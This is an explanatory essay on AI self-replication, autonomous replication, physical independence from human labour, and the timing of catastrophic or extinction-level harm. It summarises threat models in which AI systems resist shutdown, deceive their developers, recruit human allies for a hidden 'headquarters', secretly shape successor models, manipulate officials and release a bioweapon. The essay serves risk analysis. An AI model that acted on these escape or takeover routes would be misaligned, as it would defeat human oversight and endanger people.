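# Self-replication, physical independence and the timing of catastrophic harm from AI

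## What do self-replication and physical independence mean, and what is in dispute?

Self-replication is the ability of an AI system to put a working copy of itself on another computer without human help. Physical independence, which requires far more, is the ability of AI systems and the machines they operate to mine, generate power, make chips, build and repair without human labour. Both ideas are part of a dispute about when AI could kill people in large numbers. One view is that AI threatens the human species only once it can do without people, and that this may be decades away. The other is that AI could contribute to a great many deaths sooner, while people still make its chips and supply its electricity.

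Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tests whether AI has become physically independent by asking what would happen if a disease killed every human being in early 2036. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks it more likely than not that the machines would keep running, and that they could go on growing for centuries. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith expects AI to need humans as its agents in the physical world for years to come, but he still ranks AI-assisted bioterrorism first among his fears. Such an attack could come while data centres still need human technicians.

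### What an AI model runs on

Most of this argument concerns language models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so many leading developers guard their weights. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and have no practical way to recall the copies.

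A model's weights do nothing by themselves. To act, a model needs scaffolding, which is an ordinary program that gives the model a goal, reads the text it produces, carries out any commands in that text and returns the results to the model. The model and its scaffolding together are called an agent.

The agent also needs a computer, electricity and replacement chips, none of which it gets by copying its files. For a large model, the computer is usually many specialised chips (GPUs) in a data centre. A post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, puts the working life of a GPU at about five to seven years. People run and repair the grid that supplies the electricity. Replacement chips come from a supply chain in which each step has only a few key companies, scattered around the world, and much of the know-how is in the heads of engineers who learned it by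 apprenticeship.

### Copying, surviving, and doing without people

Copying is the least demanding form of self-replication for an AI system. An agent that can work in a computer's file system could copy the file that holds its weights and start a second instance. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, writes that this copying is exact and takes few resources, but that today's large models are so bulky and expensive to run that covert spread would be easy to detect. Better hardware and algorithms may change that.

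As Hintze points out, a system that merely copies its weight file produces identical offspring. Natural selection then has no differences to act on, so any adaptation has to come from something other than copying. Elad Gil, a technology investor, warned in *AI Safety* (2023) that natural selection would take over once AI systems could spawn and evolve on their own, and that it would favour those that consumed the most data centre capacity and energy. He was describing systems that rewrite their own code, not ones that only copy themselves.

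A copy on somebody else's server lasts until the owner notices it or the bill falls due. Getting past that point takes autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out the idea for METR, then named ARC Evals. On their definition an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

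- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another.

METR deliberately left breaking out of the developer's computers off the list. Thieves might steal the weights, or an employee might leak them, and METR wanted a threshold that would still be informative about the danger in that case.

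Other organisations define ARA differently. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more weight in its definition to offensive abilities, including exploiting software vulnerabilities and deceiving people. ARA here means self-replication plus the ability to obtain computing power or money, resist shutdown and adapt to new conditions. METR's list does not include resisting shutdown, but a copy without an owner would be unlikely to survive without that ability.

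ARA goes beyond copying because the copies can also cover their own running costs. Kinniment and colleagues worried about thousands or millions of copies running for years, since even crude methods such as ransomware, blackmail or paying people to commit crimes become serious at that scale. ARA does not produce any new chips, so the copies still have to rent, buy or steal computers that people made and run them on a power grid that people maintain.

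Self-sufficiency removes that last dependence. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems, together with the chips, industry, power supply and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to constantly repair power lines, buildings and machines. For a while, they could run more copies on the existing hardware by making their software more efficient. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres to house the chips and power stations to run them.

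An AI system would need more than intelligence to meet this definition. If people still did the physical work of building and maintaining power plants, the system might know how to do that work but have too few robots in place to do it once the people were gone. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies to automate the work as soon as AI can do it. Someone who expects companies to be slow disagrees with her about the future, and the definition makes that disagreement explicit.

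Independence also comes in degrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She would like somebody to map the whole chain and count the people in it. She cares about the number because a population of AI systems that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might coerce them or recruit willing defectors, long before it could do without people entirely.

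These differences are easy to miss when terms are used loosely. In 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 467* on a prototype computer virus that uses an AI model to infect machines and then runs the model on their chips. He described it as "self-sufficient". The virus doesn't need its own server, but it still needs people to make and power the machines it infects, so it is nowhere near self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. A replicator that depends on a host can still be harmful, as biological viruses are, even though they rely entirely on their host's metabolism. Hintze cites biological viruses to show that something can count as a replicator without building itself from scratch.

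### Whose aim, and whose computer

AI can contribute to deaths through misuse, misalignment or accident. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. An accident involves neither, as when a model gives fatally wrong advice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks that come from a model's competence from those that come from its failures, and such advice belongs with the failures.

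The distinction matters for the timing of harm. Smith's pandemic is a case of misuse, in which a terrorist removes the safeguards from an AI model and directs it. The terrorist supplies the motive and may not care whether the AI outlives the victims. A misaligned system with long-term aims of its own would have a reason to care, because killing people would remove those who keep it running. The argument that AI will spare humanity out of self-interest therefore does not apply to misuse.

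A rogue AI acts outside the authority of the people responsible for it, wherever it runs. An escaped AI is a rogue AI whose weights run on computers its developer does not control. An agent that breaks into another company's network while running in its developer's own data centre is rogue but has not escaped, and the developer can still switch it off. If thieves take the weights and the model then follows their instructions, this counts as misuse.

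### From one death to the loss of everything

People in this field use "catastrophic" to mean different things, and much of the disagreement about dates comes from this. The levels below distinguish the outcomes.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Individual deaths | One person or a few people die, and an AI system contributed |
| Mass casualties | Dozens of people or more die in one event, but fewer than ten million |
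| Catastrophe | One event kills at least ten million people |
| Extinction | Every human being dies |
| Permanent loss of human control | People can never again decide their own future, however many of them are alive |

The figure of ten million is a convention. Chin counts several million deaths as catastrophic, and also severe disruption of the social and political order, even if far fewer people die. Extinction differs from a large catastrophe because it requires that nobody survives. An analysis in Scientific American of ways AI might cause extinction concluded that none could happen by accident and that each would be immensely challenging to carry out.

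Permanent loss of control belongs at the bottom of the table because it may be as irreversible as extinction, even though it need not kill anyone. Smith, for example, distinguishes AI that kills people from AI that leaves them "comfortably impotent".

California's law on advanced AI starts near the other end. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of several things in that incident:

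- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Harm can meet the statute's threshold without a robot, a chip factory, or even a second copy of the model. Fifty-one serious injuries would be enough, even with no deaths. The number was a drafting choice, and an earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A low threshold makes sense because the statute is meant to make companies assess and report dangers early.

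The definition of catastrophe affects whether AI could cause one before it can survive without people. Under SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties, the answer is almost certainly yes, because one AI-assisted attack on a crowded building would be enough. If the threshold is ten million deaths, the answer depends on contested evidence about disease and infrastructure. If it is human extinction, the AI's own need for human workers becomes a serious objection to answering yes.

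### The dominance claim and the timing claim

Two claims are central to this debate. One, the dominance claim, is that most of the long-run risk from AI, counting both the probability and the size of the losses, comes after AI becomes physically independent. Gil argued in 2023 that the view of AI as a tool that people may abuse is probably right for the near future, but that over a longer period this danger is "subsumed by species level risk." The dangers he lists from AI as a tool include a hacked power grid and a global pandemic from a virus that AI helped design. He thinks humanity could survive all of them, because people could in the worst case shut down every data centre and start again.

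The timing claim is that AI could materially contribute to mass casualties, or to a catastrophe, while it still depends on people. The claim includes no date for independence and does not imply that deaths before independence would outnumber those after it.

Cotra provides the main support for the dominance claim. She holds that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us." Lee disagrees with her about the date, which he puts decades later. Smith holds the timing claim most clearly, and he also believes that a robot uprising is still some way off.

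An example with invented numbers shows how both claims can be true. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI, still dependent on people, helps to cause a pandemic that kills 50 million, and a 2 per cent chance that independent AI later kills all eight billion people. The expected deaths are 5 million from the pandemic and 160 million from the later event. About 97 per cent of the expected deaths come after independence, as the dominance claim requires, but the pandemic is five times as likely and comes first. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't imply that catastrophic harm has to wait for independence.

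Adding a 3 per cent chance that an AI-assisted pandemic kills everyone before independence contributes 240 million expected deaths, which is enough to make the dominance claim fail. Nobody knows the true figures, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) is right that no scientific method exists for finding the odds that AI kills off humanity. But the example shows that the real conflict is over how bad a pandemic could get. Gil calls an AI-designed pandemic survivable, whereas Smith thinks a set of engineered viruses could quite possibly end the species.

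Permanent loss of control raises a similar difficulty. Cotra herself finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical work. If that counts as part of the long-run risk, then some of the worst outcomes could happen before AI systems are physically independent, even if she is right that a misaligned AI could not cause human extinction until then.

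## Must AI be able to live without people before it can end humanity?

The main reason for thinking that a misaligned AI could not cause human extinction until it can do without people is the dependence argument, which runs as follows:

1. AI systems run on chips, power supplies and buildings that people make and maintain.
2. If everyone died, the maintenance would stop, and before long the AI systems would stop as well.
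3. An AI system that wants to keep running will avoid anything that would stop it.
4. So an AI system that wants to keep running will not kill everyone until AI systems and their machines can do the maintenance themselves.

A system with almost any aim that takes years to achieve has a reason to stay switched on, even if it has nothing like a fear of death, because it cannot work towards the aim once it is off.

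Cotra relies on a brief version of this argument in Planned Obsolescence, and it is one reason she prefers forecasting self-sufficiency to forecasting vaguer milestones such as artificial general intelligence. She also finds it useful to ask how a misaligned AI would become self-sufficient. A model that tried to take over in the near future would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency, and people could watch for them.

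A more ambitious version of the argument appears in online debates about AI risk and concerns the first AI systems that are slightly smarter than people. Even if one of them could talk somebody into making a dangerous virus, it would have good reasons not to. The virus would probably leave survivors, who could shut the AI down if they traced the attack to it, because at that stage people would win any physical fight. The AI would also lose the workers who keep its hardware running. It would therefore have a reason to avoid smaller catastrophes as well as extinction, since an AI that relies on chip engineers and grid operators would be worse off after a pandemic that killed a tenth of them.

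### Would the machines stop, and would the AI wait?

It is unclear how long AI systems could keep running without people. Solar panels generate electricity unattended, and critics of the dependence argument claim that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could do so for weeks or months. An AI that had prepared could have stockpiled chips and spare parts and taken control of any existing robots. It would need only one working site from which to rebuild. But its chips would wear out within a few years, and before then it would have to recreate chipmaking or invent a substitute, using the robots it already had and without engineers' unwritten know-how.

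This objection moves the threshold but doesn't remove it. Cotra allows that AI systems might find a creative way to survive even if people had done the physical work until then, and an AI that could rebuild from a single site would already be self-sufficient by her definition. AI could therefore become physically independent some time before robots run the whole supply chain, and people might not recognise that it had.

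The claim that an AI would wait also assumes that it expects to be around later. Developers often replace their models, and a misaligned model that expected its developer to retrain or delete it might prefer a small chance of surviving without people to no chance. But it would probably have safer options than mass killing, such as shaping the model that replaces it. In AI 2027, a scenario of how AI development might go over the next few years, a developer uses a misaligned system called Agent-4 for AI research. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect it and gather power on its behalf.

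### Killers who would not be held back

An AI that does not value its own survival has no reason to spare the people who maintain it. Its goal might be complete once everyone is dead, or it might give no weight to what happens afterwards.

Even this AI might need to be independent in order to succeed. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a small team that asked whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists what the AI would need:

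- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

Independence is on the list because humans are so numerous and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI might not aim to outlive humanity, but it would have to keep working after society began to collapse for long enough to reach and kill the survivors.

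One of Vermeer's own scenarios is hard to reconcile with this requirement. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people. Once enough gas was in the air, people would die out even if the AI stopped running. Before that, the AI would have to organise production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors, and without robots it would need a large human workforce.

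An AI could also be wrong about whether it needs people. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research, many robots are at work, and people still do some tasks, but no one is sure how replaceable those people are. An AI might not know either, since much of the know-how is unwritten and the only complete test is to take the people away. If it overestimated its independence and killed everyone, it would fail some time later. An AI trying to survive would have good reason to be careful, but it could still make this mistake.

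Human misuse is the largest gap in the dependence argument, which applies only when the AI itself intends to kill. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could be involved in killing all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, an institution, a few individuals, the AI itself, or nobody.

Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each possibility with a story. In the story about individuals, AI companies sell realistic simulations of the world, and some customers use them to commit atrocities and compete to commit the most shocking ones. Talk of destroying humanity becomes normal, and more people come to seriously want it. In the story about institutions, a robotics company in an armed conflict with governments releases lethal pathogens. It has a vaccine for its own staff and hopes to use it to negotiate, but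 the negotiations fail and most people die.

These stories illustrate what could happen but include no estimate of how likely it is. They also give less support than they might seem to for the idea that AI could cause extinction before it can live without people. In the stories about a state, a company and an accident, machines have already taken over much of the physical work by the time people die in large numbers. Humans trying to kill everyone would also face the difficulty Vermeer raises of reaching the survivors.

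Accidents raise the same difficulty. Critch and Tsimerman describe one that is a side effect of economic growth. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce and displace people as producers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most of the remaining people starve. This could happen only after machines had taken over nearly all the work. Before then, to end humanity, an accident would have to reach every inhabited place without anything directing it there. Vermeer thinks that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave some people alive.

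The exceptions to the dependence argument therefore matter most for events that kill tens of millions or even billions of people but leave survivors.

### Rule by an AI that still needs workers

An AI that waits to end humanity until it can do without people might still take control from them sooner. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, made this point in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team. The group argues that people who had lost control would probably never regain it, so the AI could take as long as it liked over its plans.

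Cotra also finds it plausible that AI could rule before it is independent. She adds in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. She therefore thinks safeguards should be in place before there is an obviously self-sufficient AI population.

In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI called Agent-5 is advising its company's leaders and powerful people throughout the US government by December 2027. It could plausibly launch an open coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried, so it works through ordinary politics. It slants its advice and brokers favours between politicians, and might blackmail an official if it were extremely sure of not getting caught. The plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

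AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 to build weapons and factories. Enormous salaries attract workers, and an AI called Agent-5 directs every detail of their construction work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. The AI waits until there are enough robots before it releases a biological weapon that kills everyone, according to the scenario's summary.

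The killing happens when the dependence argument predicts it would. But AI 2027 identifies December 2027, before the factory-building starts, as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. While the AI most needs human labour, it pays people to work. A scenario can't show that events will go this way, and this one relies on an AI far more capable than any person and on officials who ignore repeated warnings. It does show that workers could have no say over the future even while an AI needs them.

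### Could AI without bodies defeat humanity?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not have to be smarter than people to take over. He assumes that they have roughly human abilities, no bodies and a shared aim of overthrowing humanity, and asks whether they would succeed. By "defeat" he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

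Karnofsky's argument starts with the number of copies. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the computation used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and grow in number.

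People could respond by switching the computers off, so Karnofsky expects the AI systems to mostly behave well until they have what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property and servers that are safe from shutdown. They might use deception, threats or promises of better treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent the servers and buy the land in their own names. They might deceive the company that runs them, appearing to work for it while using its computers for their own plans. Or they might make a deal with a government. Once a headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

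Karnofsky thinks that limiting the number of AI systems would not remove the danger. A single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, win over a few people and expand from there. This might look to outsiders like a group of investors renting servers to trade on financial markets.

Karnofsky makes a good case that an AI without a body could get people to act for it, but his case that it could become safe from shutdown is weaker. Three hundred million copies would need computers on the scale of those that trained the model, and people know where such data centres are and control their electricity. A headquarters small enough to hide would hold far fewer copies at first. His argument also relies on AI systems around the world cooperating against people, including the systems that people would use to catch hostile AIs. If many of those systems stayed loyal, people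 would have a great deal of help finding a hidden headquarters.

Another objection is that an AI would have to build a whole civilisation before it could take over the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer it in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A developer can copy a trained model onto as many computers as are available, whereas a new human takes decades to raise and train. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. They therefore expect that once a million copies of an AI would be enough to take over, a million copies would soon be running.

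Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure". It could use existing computers, industrial machines and DNA synthesis laboratories to make better ones, until it no longer needed people.

This is a reasonable answer about takeover, but it does not contradict the dependence argument, because an AI that uses human infrastructure still needs the people who run it. The two sides disagree about how long that dependence lasts. A company with enough chips can start another million copies of a model very quickly, but it cannot copy a chip factory as quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to build the physical infrastructure it needs without much difficulty. Someone who doubts that intelligence can speed up construction so much will expect a longer period of dependence.

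### Why the number of workers matters

An AI that depends on people has a direct, self-interested reason to protect only those it needs. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. If the figure were 50 million, that would be about 0.6 per cent of a world population of eight billion. The true share might be higher, because workers have families and rely on farmers, doctors and others whom the guess may leave out. Even so, an AI might have little use for most people long before it could do without all of them.

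The people an AI didn't need would still have some protection, because most ways of killing billions are indiscriminate. The AI could not easily start a pandemic, a famine or a nuclear war and be sure of sparing the chip engineers it depended on.

The number of workers an AI needs also affects how it could rule. Tens of millions of workers in many countries could not all keep a secret or live under guard, and some would strike or sabotage the machines if they understood what they were working for. An AI that depended on so many people would probably have to govern through companies and governments they already accepted, and most of them might never know whom they were serving. A workforce of a few thousand would be easier to coerce or recruit, as Cotra points out, because the AI could house them on guarded sites or pay them lavishly. Each worker would be harder to replace, so a few defectors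 could do more damage, but the AI would have far fewer people to watch.

### Losing control without an escape

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

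AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, as both workers and consumers, by replacing human labour. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. If companies used AI instead of workers, people would earn less and so have less influence over what the economy produces. Companies that kept humans in charge of decisions might lose out to competitors that let AI make them.

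Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lived off taxes on AI profits to states that live off oil. It would have less reason to please its citizens, and if it automated its police and army, it would no longer have to rely on people who might refuse an order. Remedies in one area could cause trouble in another. If the state supported everyone who had lost a job, for example, citizens would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

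None of this requires an AI to disobey anyone or to leave its owner's computers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people are prosperous but decide very little. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to feed themselves, which could plausibly end in extinction.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account leaves out how people would react. All of its feedback loops make the problem worse, which Jedlička considers unrealistic because people act on what they expect a technology to do, often before it has done it. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expected AI to take away their jobs or political power might organise against it early. Jedlička expects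 major social conflict over AI and thinks that its development could split into different paths or even reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička's objection. They doubt that people would manage to coordinate, because those who resisted AI would lose ground to those who adopted it, and because AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The objection still makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't establish who would win the conflict, and some conflicts could make matters worse. For instance, two rival countries might automate their armies faster because they feared each other.

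People could also resist more effectively while machines still depended on their labor, because electricians, miners and soldiers can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues observe that past societies tended to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they relied on humans. The severe outcome, in which people can no longer feed themselves, therefore probably requires AI to have something close to physical independence. The milder outcome could come much sooner, once AI did most office work and guided most important decisions.

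A small group of people could also use AI to seize power, a danger that Davidson and colleagues (2025) examine in *AI-enabled coups*. An ordinary coup needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. AI systems that obeyed the plotters could do much of their work instead. The systems would not have to be misaligned, since they would be doing what the people controlling them asked. Afterwards, the new rulers could use AI to watch the population and break up protests before they grew, and so might stay in power indefinitely.

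The plotters might not stay in charge, however. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. If the reader is right, attempted coups make an AI takeover more likely.

A more basic objection is that software cannot occupy a parliament or arrest an opponent. Until there are enough drones and robots to replace soldiers and police, a coup still needs armed people who are willing to obey. This limits how soon a coup could rely on AI alone, but it does not mean that AI must first be physically independent. A regime could automate its security forces while people still ran the mines and power stations, and many dictatorships have lasted for decades with an entirely human workforce.

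The dependence argument therefore supports only the conclusion that physical independence is close to necessary for deliberate extinction by an AI that wants to persist. The main exceptions are an AI that misjudges its own position and one that gambles because it expects to be shut down. Physical independence is not necessary for a catastrophe that people cause with AI's help, for rule by an AI that pays or coerces its workers, or for a lasting seizure of power by a small group.

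## How soon could AI run mines, chip factories and power plants without people?

An AI with the goal of staying in operation has little reason to kill everyone before machines can replace human workers, and informed people disagree by decades about when that will be. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would exist within ten. In his debate with Cotra, Lee put the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

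Cotra gives better than even odds by 2036, while Lee gives less than one in ten by 2046. Neither figure comes from a formal model. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software work in parallel, while AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, and in his experience machines in the physical world always take longer than people predict.

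### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra measures automation by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all its human workers left. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, published in Planned Obsolescence, she names three levels:

- adequacy, when the machines alone could produce something, however slowly and wastefully;
- parity, when losing the AI systems would slow the industry more than losing the people would;
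- supremacy, when output would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because there would be no harvest without people to run the machinery, even though yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent if modern machinery were removed. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program.

Cotra applies these levels to AI research and to AI production, which covers chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and everything else that AI runs on. Production adequacy is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient. Production supremacy would come well after that. Cotra argues that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could trivially take over the world.

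She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and will reach it in the next couple of years. Nobody could easily tell when it happened, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. She expects research parity about two years later and research supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots and make chips. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

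Ryan Greenblatt estimates dates for some of these milestones in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). He gives Cotra's medians as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. His own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although his production milestone also covers the work of winning wars. He warns that his estimates are unstable and had moved noticeably in a single week.

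Cotra's dates are not quite consistent. In the debate she gave a "10-year 50% forecast" for self-sufficiency, which means even odds by about 2036. But her median for production parity, which is harder to reach than self-sufficiency, is mid-2032, and that implies even odds of self-sufficiency before then. The gap of four years or more is small compared with her disagreement with Lee, but it suggests that none of these dates is precise.

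Forecasters shortened their general AI timelines in early 2026. Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

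These updates are mostly about software. Greenblatt was most surprised by how well AI did on large programming tasks that a computer can check easily, since the AI can test its work, find the mistake and try again. He finds it much weaker where checking takes a lot of effort or the work needs good judgement. Repairing a power line or adjusting a chipmaking machine is probably hard for AI in the same way, because each attempt takes time and a failed one can break something. Faster progress in programming is therefore only weak evidence about physical independence, unless AI researchers can use it to speed up robotics.

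### Do robots lack brains or bodies?

Cotra thinks inadequate software is the main reason humanoid robots are not very useful today. If she is right, better AI could make existing designs useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also fall far short of human ones, particularly in their hands and durability.

An experiment by the robotics company Physical Intelligence offers some support to both sides. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of fifteen everyday tasks, including using a key, spreading peanut butter and hanging up a dress shirt. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes the company's attempts at them. The company took a general model that it had already trained on large amounts of robot data and trained it further on each task, using under nine hours of new data for most of them.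 The robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average. The company also gave the task training to a standard model that understood images and text but had no earlier robot training, and this model did not succeed at any of the tasks.

Better software raised the result from none to half, which gives some support to Cotra's view. But the robot's body also limited what it could do. The company's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could not peel an orange without a metal tool.

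Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company completed eleven of the fifteen within months. Holson told the magazine that he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from at least fifteen.

But these robots had practised the tasks. Holson warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards coping with such changes takes about ten times as much data. A robot that maintained a power station without people would constantly encounter faults and objects it had not practised on.

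There is much less evidence on how robots handle unfamiliar work. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots' performance on 14 tasks for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They found that companies rarely show a robot coping with new objects or places, and they advise readers not to assume it can. However, one Physical Intelligence model folded 50 items of laundry it had not seen before in an unfamiliar home, and another tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, though often not at the first attempt.

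Repair and construction work is further behind. The closest any robot had come to assembling unfamiliar furniture was positioning one type of plank while a person drove all the screws. No robot had tried to connect the cables inside a desktop computer, a cramped job of the kind that data centres need. One system plugged in four types of rigid connector without failing, but it took 27 seconds each time and the ports were easy to reach.

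Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can partly make up for this by working 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot that is three times slower than a person does almost seven hours of human work, while one that is ten times slower does only two.

### Hands and touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes the most detailed case that robot hands are the obstacle. He notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one laboratory video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

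Brooks mainly criticizes the plan, which he attributes to Tesla and the robot maker Figure, to teach robots by showing them videos of people working. Learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, but Brooks argues that in each case engineers already had good ways to record the signal and keep the parts that matter. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. He also observes that no one has built jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, and that the standard robot hand is still the two-fingered gripper of the 1960s. He expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

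The Holson tasks count against part of this argument. Brooks quotes Holson, who works with him, on the limits of robots that have no sense of force or touch. Three months later, Physical Intelligence's robots were turning keys and spreading peanut butter using only cameras. Holson thinks a robot with a camera close to its gripper can estimate force from how far the rubber fingers and the object bend, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what this could do. But the robot was about five times slower than a person at using a key, and Rivière and Denain suspect that the company had trained it on those particular locks.

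One reader of Brooks's essay also pointed out that the woman with numb fingertips had relied on touch all her life and still found a new method in about 20 seconds. Another pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that this woman could not do many factory jobs at a normal pace, and that people often identify objects by touch in places they cannot see. Maintenance workers do this whenever they reach behind a panel, so his reply is relevant to whether robots could maintain power stations and chip factories.

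Robots may not need hands as good as ours, though. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, say, bigger knobs. The redesign would take time, but it would be easier than reproducing the human hand.

Brooks also warns that full-size walking robots are dangerous when they fall, and advises people to stay at least three metres away. This could delay their use in homes and shared workplaces, but not in factories without people.

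### How many robots could there be?

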